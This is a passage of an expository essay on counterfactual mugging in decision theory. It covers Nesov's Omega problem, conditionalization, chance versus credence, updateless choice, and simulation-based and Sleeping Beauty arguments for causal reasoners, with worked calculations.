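# Does the probability of a situation become one once you are in it? Counterfactual reasoning in one-off decisions

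## The choice, and the ideas needed to discuss it

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it wants and believes. A predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. Its only argument is that if a coin had landed the other way, it would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 in the present situation. Few people dispute that someone who hears of the deal before the toss should commit to paying. People disagree about whether to pay once the coin has landed the wrong way.

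Counterfactual mugging has a similar name to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises or threatens something so vast that paying seems worthwhile even if there is only a tiny chance the stranger is telling the truth. In Pascal's mugging the stranger's claim is almost certainly false. In counterfactual mugging the agent knows the claim is true, but the outcome that would have made the agent rich didn't happen.

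### The problem and its stipulations

Vladimir Nesov posted the problem in March 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, under the title *Counterfactual Mugging*. His predictor is Omega, a stock character on that site who can foresee what people will do. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 if it predicted that you would pay the $100 when asked on tails, and nothing otherwise.

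Nesov added several stipulations that rule out most of the easy ways to avoid the problem. Omega is honest and you know it, so you can't refuse on the ground that the deal might be a con. Omega's predictions are reliable. Your decision will change nothing else, so there is no hidden reward for paying. You will never meet Omega again. You knew nothing of the deal until Omega told you how the coin had landed, so you had no chance to promise anything beforehand.

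The stipulation that the deal is unique matters more than it seems to. A commenter under Nesov's post offered a more everyday version, in which a sweepstakes company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. Only two tickets are left when its van reaches your house, and you are out. Your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf, picks the loser, and later asks you for his $100 back. It is very natural to think that you owe him, but other commenters explained why this case is easier than Nesov's. You have a long friendship with Bob, repaying him is partly an investment in that friendship, and you would like him to do similar favours again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld the winnings from a friend who was unwilling to repay him. In Nesov's case, you have no friendship with Omega and will never deal with it again, and the prize does depend on whether you would pay after losing.

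Nesov made the coin deterministic as well as fair because of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a different world. If Omega's coin were a quantum coin, you could pay for the sake of a real person very like you who is collecting $10,000 in another world. Nesov therefore assumed that the coin lands the same way in almost all of those worlds, so practically nobody collects the $10,000.

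Calling such a coin fair describes a credence rather than a chance. Chance is the objective probability of an event at a time, whatever anyone believes. Credence is an agent's degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. The contents of a sealed letter are settled, and whoever sealed it knows them, but you might still have a credence of one half that it holds good news. Likewise, the chance that Nesov's coin would land tails was 1, or close to it, all along, and the "one half" in the problem is the credence you had about a toss of this kind, or would have had if anyone had asked.

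As a commenter pointed out, the figure of one half also requires that Omega settled on the deal without foreseeing how the coin would land. If Omega offered such deals only when it already knew that the coin would land tails, one half would be the wrong probability to start from, and the case for paying would fail.

### The two calculations

A branch is one way the coin could have landed, together with everything that follows from it. There are two branches and two things you might be disposed to do, so the problem fits in a small table.

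| | Heads | Tails | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column comes from weighting each branch by one half:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000 − $50 = $4,950.

Judged from before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 more than being someone who refuses.

Now do the sum again with what you know when Omega is standing in front of you. Heads gets a weight of 0 and tails a weight of 1:

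0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100.

Refusing is still worth $0, so it is better by $100. Neither calculation contains an error. They use the same payoffs and differ only in the weights given to them.

Nesov pointed out that with advance notice, you could have avoided the difficulty by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused Omega. On tails, you would then lose $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, so even someone who considered only the tails case would pay. In the actual problem you have no contract, so whether you pay depends only on how you reason.

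### Where the problem came from

These questions grew out of Newcomb's problem. A predictor sets out two boxes, a clear one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The opaque box is already filled or empty when you choose, so many philosophers conclude that you may as well take both. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that rational agents should win, and that people who reliably leave without the million are not winning. Nesov asked whether giving up $100 counts as winning in this sense when the benefit is only counterfactual.

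The idea of paying for a benefit in a branch that did not happen is older than Nesov's post. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) discussed a version of Newcomb's problem with a random event and two simulations of the agent. The agent finds that the large box is empty. Drescher argued that it should still pass up the $1,000, for the sake of the million it would have received if the random event had gone the other way. Drescher's agent has to deduce how the random event turned out, whereas Nesov's Omega announces the result, which is part of why Nesov's version became the standard.

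A third version seems to date from 2007, though the evidence is second-hand. A comment under Nesov's post quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran on the ideas of Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Von Korff imagined a traveller in Ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives a gold coin to a traveller who would have given the penny if they had met a beggar instead. A selfish traveller who meets a beggar seems to have no reason to give the penny, yet a policy of giving does best overall. Because the meetings happen every day, a generous traveller can expect to come out ahead in the long run, which makes the case much less strange than Nesov's, where the agent has only one meeting and has already lost the toss.

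### Belief, value and plans

Learning that the coin landed tails changes what you should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a standard account of how, called conditionalization or updating. You drop your credence to zero in each possibility that your new evidence rules out, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Suppose you have lost your keys, and your credences are 0.5 that they are in your coat, 0.3 that they are in the kitchen and 0.2 that they are in the car. You search the coat thoroughly and find nothing. Your credence in the coat falls to 0, while the kitchen rises to 0.6 and the car to 0.4. The kitchen is still one and a half times as likely as the car, because not finding the keys in the coat has no bearing on which of the other two places they are in.

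As a formula, for a claim H and evidence E:

new credence in H = old credence in (H and E) ÷ old credence in E.

The credences on the right-hand side are your prior credences, meaning the ones you held, or would have held, before getting the evidence. For the coin, H is heads and E is tails. The old credence in "heads and tails" is 0 and the old credence in tails is 0.5, so the new credence in heads is 0 ÷ 0.5 = 0. *Conditionalization*, a handbook chapter, explains the rule by the idea that what we learn should reflect what we earlier supposed. Before the toss, your credence in heads, supposing that the coin lands tails, would have been 0. When you learn that it did land tails, you come to believe what you had only supposed, so your credence in heads should now be 0.

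Beliefs guide action by way of expected utility, the average of how good the possible outcomes are for the agent, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The orthodox rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* puts it, is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value by the agent's own lights. Say that carrying an umbrella costs you 1 unit of bother, that getting soaked costs you 10, and that your credence in rain is 0.3. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × −10 = −3, against −1 for carrying it, so you should carry it. (The dollar sums above treat money as if it were utility, which is harmless here. Nothing in the puzzle depends on how fast the pleasure of money wears off.)

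A policy, or plan, is a rule that assigns an act to each situation you might find yourself in. Carrying an umbrella this morning is an act, while "carry it whenever the probability of rain is above one in ten" is a policy. The difference is easy to miss in counterfactual mugging, because you have a decision to make in only one situation. You do the same thing there whether you choose the act of paying or follow a policy of paying if asked, but you count different outcomes when you add up the value of each.

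The ex ante value of a policy is its expected utility calculated with the prior, over all the branches. The ex post value of an act is its expected utility after you conditionalize on everything you know when you act. For example, a policy of insuring a house against fire may be well worth having at the start of the year, because it pays out in the branch where the house burns down. If the house is still standing on New Year's Eve, the family can see that this year's premium bought them nothing, but they don't usually conclude that they were foolish to insure. However, they have already paid, whereas Omega asks for payment after the outcome is known. Omega's request is more like a premium due on New Year's Eve, after a year without a fire, to an insurer who would have covered only the sort of family that pays such bills. Paying Omega has an ex ante value of $4,950 and an ex post value of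 −$100.

There are also two views about what it means for an outcome to depend on an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the matter with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying raises the probability of passing. Wolfgang Schwarz, who uses the same student in his textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, concludes that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts.

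But independent in which sense? Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory values it by what it would be evidence for. The student should study on either view. A visit to the doctor pulls them apart, at least on a crude reading. People who go to the doctor are more often ill than people who stay at home, so your going is some evidence that you are ill, though it certainly doesn't make you ill. A causal reasoner ignores that correlation, and a crude evidential reasoner counts it against going. (Defenders of the evidential theory reply that you already know your symptoms, and that given the symptoms the visit tells you nothing more.)

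Neither theory, in its ordinary form, gives you a reason to pay Omega. Once you have conditionalized on tails, you know you won't get the $10,000. Paying would neither cause you to get it nor be evidence that you will.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which diagrams how decisions and decision rules affect outcomes, points out that acting as you would ideally have precommitted to act takes two changes together. You choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and you stop conditioning on your observations. With Nesov's numbers, neither change alone is enough to make a causal reasoner pay. If you choose a rule but still give tails a weight of 1, the rule "pay if asked" is worth −$100. If you return to equal weights but count only the effects of this one act, paying costs you $100 in the tails branch and changes nothing in the heads branch, so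 it is worth 0.5 × $100 = $50 less than refusing. You get the expected $4,950 only by making both changes. Doing what the policy with the highest ex ante value prescribes for your situation is called updateless choice, and updateless decision theory is a general theory built on it.

### What could justify giving heads any weight

The same problem can arise without a peculiar benefactor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a card game with the same structure. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who is very good at working out how Alice reasons, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she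 draws a high card, for an average loss of 50¢. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25¢ every time. To get the lower average loss, Alice must therefore accept a certain loss of 25¢ when she holds a low card, in order to reduce her loss in the case where she drew a high one, even though she knows she didn't.

Alice needs to imagine how things would be if she had observed something different, which Demski and Garrabrant call an observation counterfactual. Wondering what you would have done if the departure board had shown a delay is an example. The more familiar act counterfactual supposes that you do something other than what you will in fact do, as when you wonder what would happen if you took the later train.

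Everyone in this dispute accepts that the coin landed tails. Even a person who pays Omega would not bet on heads at any odds. The disagreement is about whether an agent must always use its present credences as the weights in a decision. One commenter under Nesov's post leaned towards saying yes. This commenter would have agreed to the deal when the probabilities were one half each but saw no reason to agree now that they were 1 and 0, and suspected that they had missed the point somehow. Another held that what you would do in a situation and what you would like to precommit to doing in it should be the same question for a rational agent.

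Schwarz's remarks on Newcomb's problem are a reason for some caution about the second view. Schwarz grants that if you can bind yourself before the prediction, you should. But binding yourself in effect turns your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, with no decision left to make. Even if it would have been good to be bound, it doesn't yet follow that an unbound person who can see the coin should act as if they were. Omega's agent is unbound and certainly in the tails branch, so a defender of the second view has to explain why it may reason as if it might not have been in that branch.

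## Establishing what has been learned, and whether it is certain

The objection to paying assumes that the probability of tails is now 1. This could mean that the chance of tails is 1, because the coin has already landed. It could mean that the agent's credence in tails is 1, because Omega has announced the result. Or it could mean that the agent should give tails a weight of 1, and heads a weight of 0, when evaluating its options. These claims are easy to confuse, but only the claim about weights gives the agent a reason to keep its money.

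### Chance, credence and weight

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis explains how chance varies with time by describing someone who explores a labyrinth and tosses a coin at every fork to choose a path. When the explorer enters at 11:00, the chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42%. By 11:30 the explorer has strayed into a bad region, and the chance has fallen to 26%. The explorer then has better luck, and by 11:45 the chance has risen to 78%. At 11:49 the explorer reaches the centre, and the chance is 100% from then on. On this view, once something has happened, there is no longer any chance that it went otherwise.

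Now toss a fair coin and clap a hand over it before anyone can look. If Lewis is right, the chance that it landed tails is already either 0 or 1. Your credence in tails should still be one half. Lewis connects the two with a rule that he calls the Principal Principle. If you knew the chance of an outcome, and had no evidence that bears on the outcome more directly than the chance does, your credence should equal the chance. If you don't know the chance, you average over the values it might have. Say you have a credence of 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that it is 35%, and a credence of 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408 = 0.62. For the coin under the hand the sum is simpler:

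0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

It also makes sense to bet on the covered coin as if it hadn't landed. A ticket that pays $100 on heads is worth about $50 to you, even though it is already either a winner or a loser. Similarly, if Omega offered its deal with the coin covered and asked you to bind yourself to pay on tails, everyone in the dispute would agree that doing so has an expected value of $4,950. Paying therefore starts to look foolish only once you know how the coin landed, rather than as soon as it lands.

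Credence in an outcome can also rise to one while its chance stays the same. Eagle (2012), in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, imagines a crystal ball that reveals how a coin will land before anyone has tossed it. If you trust the ball and it shows heads, you should be confident of heads, but you can still believe that the coin is fair, with a one-half chance of heads.

Eagle discusses a proposal by Carl Hoefer that, contrary to Lewis, chances don't depend on time at all. If so, the chance of heads on yesterday's toss is still one half today, and we are sure of the result only because we have far more evidence about the past than about the future. Eagle agrees with Lewis about worlds like ours but thinks the past could be chancy in some possible circumstances. There is a similar disagreement about Nesov's deterministic coin. On one common view, a deterministic world has no chances except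 0 and 1, but Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, develops an account on which a flipped coin can have a chance of about one half even in such a world.

The puzzle doesn't depend on which view is right. As Eagle points out, once your evidence includes the result, your credence in it is 1 on either view. Nobody would bet on the side that lost yesterday because its chance was "still" one half. You therefore can't justify paying Omega by the chance of heads, or refusing by the fact that the coin has landed.

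The remaining claim, about weights, is the one in dispute. Being certain of tails is a belief, and it takes a further argument to show that you should give heads no weight when you choose. The dispute wouldn't matter much, though, if you were never really certain of tails.

### How certain a report can make you

Lewis says that if a coin was tossed at noon and a fairly reliable witness tells you that it fell heads, your credence in heads that afternoon should be not far short of 100%. For a similar case with numbers, suppose a witness who is right 99 times in 100 reports tails. Before the report, your credence that the coin would land tails and the witness would say so was 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and your credence that it would land heads and the witness would wrongly say "tails" was 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. These add up to 0.5, so your credence in heads after hearing "tails" should be 0.005 ÷ 0.5,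 or 1%.

Whether conditionalization makes you certain of a claim depends on what you count as your evidence. If your evidence is that the coin landed tails, your new credence in tails is 1, since any claim is certain given itself. If your evidence is that a witness said "tails", you keep a little credence in heads. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, draws a related distinction between how likely something is given E and how likely it is given that you learn E. In her example, she is buying her son either a green lizard or a red salamander. The distinction makes no difference here, because the pet is certain to be green both given that it is the lizard and given that you learn it is the lizard.

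Supposing that a coin landed tails can be very different from supposing that a stranger tells you so, especially when the stranger wants money. If you suppose that a stranger tells you the coin landed tails and asks for $100 because of that, you have a pretty good reason to suspect fraud. Merely supposing that the coin landed tails gives you no such reason.

You should also be careful about how much you take yourself to have learned. Once your credence in heads is 0, conditionalization can never raise it, because the rule only rescales the credences you have, and any multiple of zero is zero. Partly for this reason, Lewis requires a reasonable initial credence function to give zero only to the impossible. Someone who started by giving zero to some possibilities would refuse to believe them whatever the evidence. His requirement applies only to the credences you have before any evidence, so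 you can still become certain of something by learning it.

Nesov ruled out this escape by stipulating that Omega is honest and that you know it. When one reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* changed the request from $100 to the murder of fifteen people, another still replied that you would be more likely to have gone insane than to be facing such an offer. This may well be true, and it is a good reason to refuse. But as a third commenter said, it dodges the question of what you should do if you are sane.

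### Doubting tails is not enough

Doubt about the coin is also a weaker reason to pay than one might expect. Suppose you keep a 1% credence in heads after Omega says "tails". The effect of paying depends on why Omega said it.

Perhaps Omega misread the coin. It landed heads, but Omega thinks it landed tails, so it will take your $100 and give you nothing. In that case paying costs you $100 whichever way the coin landed:

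0.01 × −$100 + 0.99 × −$100 = −$100.

Increasing the doubt makes no difference. You could be 90% sure that Omega had misread the coin and paying would still be worth −$100.

Alternatively, Omega is testing you. The coin landed heads, Omega is pretending otherwise to see what you will do, and if you hold out the $100 it will wave the money away and give you $10,000. Now the sum is

0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $100 − $99 = $1,

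and you should pay, if only just. The break-even point is a credence of 1 in 101.

Your credence in heads is the same in both cases, yet you should refuse in one and pay in the other. The choice depends on how likely you think it is that you are in a branch where *paying now* earns the $10,000. For a causal reasoner, paying earns the money only if it causes you to receive it. If Omega settled the matter yesterday based on its prediction, paying $100 today is too late to affect the outcome, although an evidential reasoner would treat your paying as very good news.

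A doubt strengthens the case for paying only if it is about something that links your present act to the prize. Someone who only doubts Omega's eyesight or their own hearing therefore has no more reason to pay than someone with no doubts.

### Perhaps you are the prediction

Asking how Omega makes its predictions raises a doubt of this kind. If the coin lands heads, Omega has to find out what you would have done on tails. It could simulate you in such detail that the simulation thinks and feels as you do, tell the simulated person that the coin landed tails, ask them for $100 and see whether they pay.

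If that is Omega's method, then the heads branch contains somebody who, like you, has just heard that the coin landed tails and is wondering whether to pay. You can't tell from anything you see or remember which of the two you are. If you are the simulated one, the coin really landed heads, and your paying will cause Omega to give the real you $10,000.

People first used this idea on Newcomb's problem, where the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested it in 2005. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work it out with numbers ("CDT" is causal decision theory, and "anthropics" is reasoning about who and where you might be). If you have equal credence in being the real agent and being the simulated one, taking only the opaque box is better by

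0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A causal reasoner normally takes both boxes. Here it takes one because it recognizes that it might be in a position to bring about a million dollars. This choice is fully consistent with causal decision theory, which values an act only by what the act brings about.

The same reasoning works on Omega. Suppose that Omega runs the simulation only if the coin lands heads, since on tails it can just ask you. Each branch then contains exactly one person who hears "tails": the real you in the tails branch, and the simulated you in the heads branch. If you split your credence evenly between them, paying is worth

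0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

(The simulated person's $100 is imaginary, so nobody loses it.) This is exactly the ex ante value of paying, and the agent gets it without updateless reasoning, by conditionalizing on everything it knows and picking the act with the best expected effects.

Suppose Omega runs the simulation before the toss, so that there is a simulated you however the coin lands. Then two people hear "tails" if the coin lands tails, and only one does if it lands heads. Philosophers disagree about how to divide your credence among the three. Their standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Conitzer (2015) describes in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (*de se* beliefs are beliefs about oneself, such as who one is or what day it is). Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday.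 On tails they wake her on Monday and, after erasing her memory of that waking, on Tuesday. The problem is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

"Halfers" answer one half. This was her credence on Sunday, and she has learned nothing new, as she always knew that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer one third, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow a toss of heads. Both then divide the credence they give to tails equally between the two days. When Omega simulates you however the coin lands, the two methods give different figures:

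| Where you might be | What paying achieves | Thirder's credence | Halfer's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, and real | −$100 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, and simulated | $0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Heads, and simulated | +$10,000 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Value of paying | | $3,300 | $4,975 |

In the tails branch, the simulated person's act changes nothing because that branch offers no prize. For a thirder, the value of paying is ($10,000 + $0 − $100) ÷ 3 = $3,300. For a halfer, it is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $4,975. The earlier figure of $4,950 doesn't depend on which view you hold, because when each branch contains just one person who hears "tails", halfers and thirders who count only such people both split their credence evenly.

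Paying is the better choice on all these figures, but with other stakes the choice of method can change the decision. Suppose Omega asks for $150 on tails and pays $100 on heads. Before the toss, this deal is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $150 = −$25, so you wouldn't want to be someone who pays. A thirder gets ($100 + $0 − $150) ÷ 3, which is about −$17, and refuses, while a halfer gets 0.5 × $100 − 0.25 × $150 = $12.50 and pays.

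The thirder gives "heads, and simulated" the same weight as "tails, and real", just as the calculation before the toss gives heads the same weight as tails. The halfer gives "heads, and simulated" twice the weight of "tails, and real". Conitzer proves a general version of this for games he calls additive, in which Beauty's acts don't affect her later awakenings, and the effect of each act on the total payoff doesn't depend on what she does at her other awakenings. In these games, a thirder who reasons causally always maximises ex ante value, while a halfer who reasons causally sometimes fails to.

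### How far the argument generalises

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal reasoner can always reach the policy with the highest ex ante value by adopting suitable beliefs about where the reasoner might be. In their setting, an agent chooses a policy, which can be random, such as "pay with probability 0.7". Dependants are other parts of the world whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin who thinks much as the agent does. A dependence function F gives the probability of a dependant's act when the agent performs the corresponding act with probability p. For a predictor who simulates the agent once and copies the simulated act, F(p) = p. For a predictor who is right 75% of the time, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

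They calculate ex ante value evidentially, by conditioning on the policy. Everything correlated with a policy therefore counts, whether or not the policy causes it. The distinction matters if, for instance, the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's genes. A causal reasoner looking ahead from any time after its birth would see no benefit in committing to one box, because its genes are already fixed.

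The causal reasoner in their setting judges one act at a time. It assumes that it will follow its policy at every other point, and asks whether a different act here and now would have better effects, averaged over all the places it might be. If no other act would, the policy is ratifiable. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that, when every dependant is an exact copy of the agent, a policy with the highest ex ante value is always ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses a general form of thirding. Cooper and colleagues extend this to dependants that only partly resemble the agent. They prove that some credences always make the best policies ratifiable, provided the dependence functions are differentiable, which roughly means that they have no jumps or sharp corners.

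The proof builds on the simulation story. A predictor who is right 75% of the time behaves like one who tosses a coin and then either simulates the agent or guesses at random. Many other dependence functions also describe a dependant that runs a fixed number of simulations and acts on the results. When no such story matches a function exactly, Cooper and colleagues find a story that gets the effects of small changes in the agent's policy right, which is all a causal reasoner needs to judge single acts. In the most general version, they drop the simulations. The agent's credence that it "is" a given dependant then depends on how often the dependant acts and how sensitive its behaviour is to the agent's policy.

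Being ratifiable is a much weaker property than being best. Cooper and colleagues show that a policy is ratifiable on these credences exactly when ex ante value doesn't slope upwards from it in the direction of any act. Someone who looked for the top of a mountain by stopping wherever the ground didn't slope upwards might stop on a foothill, or at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is level. In one of their examples, twins play a prisoner's dilemma, and one of them has to choose twice without remembering the first time. The best policy for the other twin is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, and this is ratifiable. Never cooperating is also ratifiable, and so is cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available.

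Omega could exploit this. Suppose it asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads, so that paying is worth −50¢ before the toss. On heads it runs two simulations of you and gives you the $100 only if both pay. A thirder has a credence of one third in being the real person on tails, and one third in being each simulation. If you expect to refuse, paying as one simulation earns nothing because the other will refuse, so you may as well refuse. But if you expect to pay, either simulation could lose the $100 by refusing, so paying is better by ($100 + $100 − $101) ÷ 3 = $33. Both policies are therefore ratifiable, even though paying loses money on average. This can't happen in Nesov's problem, which has a single simulation. There, the ex ante value of paying with probability p is $4,950 × p, which is highest when p is 1, so certain payment is the only ratifiable policy.

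The results also depend on assumptions that Cooper and colleagues show are necessary. For example, the results can fail when a dependence function has a jump. Suppose someone gives you a bottle of wine, which a predictor poisoned yesterday if it predicted that you would drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow that policy and you are the real person, the wine is safe, and drinking it would gain you 1. If you are the predictor, your choice makes no difference, because the real person won't drink either way. So as a causal reasoner you would rather drink, and the best policy isn't ratifiable.

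This failure occurs on every sensible theory of where you might be. Cooper and colleagues prove it for every theory that gives some credence to your being yourself, treats your act as making a difference to what you do, and gives no credence to situations that your policy rules out. If Omega rewarded only people who were certain to pay, and gave nothing to someone who would pay 99.9% of the time, its dependence function would also have a jump, so the positive results don't cover that case.

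They also assume that the agent and its dependants randomise independently. Suppose you may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor has simulated you and put $3 in whichever box the simulated you didn't take. If you and the simulation can each toss your own coin, you should pick a box at random, for an average gain of 50¢. If you can't, you will both make the same choice, so any box you take will be empty and the best policy is to take neither. Yet if you might be the real agent, at least one box will look worth buying, whatever you believe about the simulation. (If the simulation took neither, the predictor put the $3 in a random box, so each is worth $1.50 on average.) So changing your beliefs about where you are doesn't help here.

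### Good payoffs do not make a belief true

In the cases the theorems cover, a causal reasoner with suitable credences about being a simulation will find the best policy ratifiable. Conitzer gives an example that casts doubt on whether this shows the credences are correct.

Experimenters wake Beauty three times, erasing her memory in between, and each time she presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it all three times. She has watched others take part and is sure that her choices on the other two awakenings match each other. If she presses Left on those, pressing Right now gets her $300 instead of $200. If she presses Right on those, pressing Right now gets her $100 instead of nothing. As a causal reasoner, she therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left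 every time would have got her $200.

Now add a biased coin. With a probability of 99% it lands heads and Beauty plays the game just described. With a probability of 1% it lands tails, and she simply gets $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times in either case, so her credence in heads should plainly be 99%. With this credence she presses Right, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $0 = $99. But suppose she has somehow got the numbers backwards and is 99% confident of tails. Then she presses Left, and her expected payoff is

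0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $300 = $201.

Beauty's mistaken belief more than doubles her expected winnings, but nobody would say that this makes it correct. Conitzer compares her to a gambler who bets on red because he thinks it comes up two thirds of the time, and wins. Unlike the gambler, who is lucky on one spin, Beauty profits from her mistake even on average. Conitzer acknowledges that one could blame causal decision theory for this, but he isn't willing to do so himself.

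Payoffs are hard to use in defending the simulation argument against someone who refuses Omega. Even in additive games, where thirders do well, Conitzer doesn't think the result settles the matter. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should no longer care about her ex ante payoff and should do what is best by her current beliefs. The person who keeps the $100 reasons the same way about the coin. If we choose credences because they recommend the policy with the highest ex ante value, we can't use them to persuade someone who doubts that ex ante value is what matters. The credences need independent support, such as evidence that Omega runs simulations.

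### When the predictor simulates nobody

You don't need much of this evidence. Let c be your credence, before the toss, that Omega predicts by running a conscious simulation on heads. Somebody hears "tails" if the coin lands tails, which has a probability of 0.5, or if it lands heads and Omega runs such a simulation, which has a probability of 0.5 × c. Your credence that you are the simulation should therefore be c ÷ (1 + c), and the value of paying is

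($10,000 × c − $100) ÷ (1 + c).

This is positive whenever c is above 1%. Paying is worth about $98 at a credence of 2%, and about −$50 at 0.5%. So in practice, someone who met Omega and had no idea how it worked might have good reason to pay.

But this reason depends on how Omega makes its prediction, which Nesov's problem doesn't specify. Omega could predict your choice without simulating anyone conscious, by using a brain scan or a thorough study of how people like you behave, just as a friend can predict what you will order in a restaurant. If you know that Omega works like this, then c is 0 and paying is worth −$100 again.

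Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps identify with the prediction even so. If whether you might be something depends only on how it behaves or functions, you could be a prediction that always matches your act as easily as you could be an exact copy. The argument would then work for almost any predictor, but this view is hard to accept. You know that you are conscious and looking at Omega. If the prediction is a line in Omega's notes, which isn't looking at anything, you seem to have conclusive evidence that you aren't it.

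The simulation argument also assumes that the simulated person cares about somebody outside the simulation, who would receive the $10,000. Conitzer describes a Beauty who cares only about the chocolate she gets immediately after each choice. A simulated agent with preferences like hers would have no reason to pay, even if it were sure that it was a simulation and that the coin had landed heads.

Finally, the argument conflicts with the stipulations in *Counterfactual Mugging* that Omega is honest and that your decision changes nothing else. A simulated person who is told that the coin landed tails is told something false, and if they pay, the real person gets $10,000. You can believe that you might be this simulated person only if you doubt the description of the problem. Such doubt is reasonable in real life, but if the description is true and you know it, your credence in heads is 0 and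 you cannot be a simulation. A decision to pay then has to be based on a branch that you are certain you are not in.

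## Supposing what did not happen: other acts and other observations

Anyone who compares several options considers things that won't happen, because they will take only one of the options. This is similar to basing a decision on something you know didn't happen, which may seem improper. If you carried an umbrella this morning, you may have thought about the soaking you would have risked by leaving it at home. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, likewise start from the observation that when people weigh a major decision, it is rational for them to ask of each act what would happen if they performed it. So someone who refuses to pay Omega can't object to counterfactual reasoning in general. They need to explain why you may suppose that you pay but may not suppose that the coin landed heads.

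### Three ways of supposing an act

Most theories of choice share a general form, which Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out. You multiply the value of each outcome by the credence you give it on the supposition that you perform the act, and add up the results. The theories disagree about what supposing an act does to your credences. If S is a state of the world, such as rain, and u(A, S) is how good it is to do A in that state, the three classic formulas are:

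Savage: U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

Jeffrey: U(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Gibbard and Harper: U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A, S)

The sign Σ means that you add up over all the states.

In Leonard Savage's formula, P(S) is your credence in the state S, and you use the same credences as weights for every option. In the umbrella calculation, for example, your credence in rain was 0.3 whether or not you carried the umbrella.

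In Richard Jeffrey's formula, P(S | A) is your credence in state S given that you do A. You conditionalize on A, as if you had learned that you would do it. The possibilities in which you do A keep their relative probabilities, but your credence in anything correlated with the act can change.

In Gibbard and Harper's formula, "A □→ S" means "if I did A, S would hold". To evaluate it, you hold fixed whatever the act wouldn't affect. In *An argument against some causal decision theories*, Schwarz imagines a day of heavy rain and someone who would like to go for a walk, but only if it isn't raining. The formula gives sensible advice only if "if I went for a walk" means supposing a walk in the rain, rather than a dry day on which this person would gladly have gone out. As Kment explains, causal decision theorists usually ensure this by supposing that history runs as it actually did until the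 act, or shortly before it, and then follows the laws of nature. If the world is deterministic, the actual past and laws lead only to what you actually do, so supposing another act requires a small break in the laws.

Newcomb's problem brings out the differences. Say the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever option people take, and your credence that the opaque box is full is one half. On Jeffrey's formula, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth

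0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

On Gibbard and Harper's formula, the box would be just as likely to be full whatever you did, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. With Savage's formula, the answer depends on how you describe the states. You get Gibbard and Harper's figures if the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", and Jeffrey's if they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Both descriptions make the states independent of the act in some sense, since your choice doesn't affect whether the box is full, and the predictor is 99% likely to be right whichever you choose.

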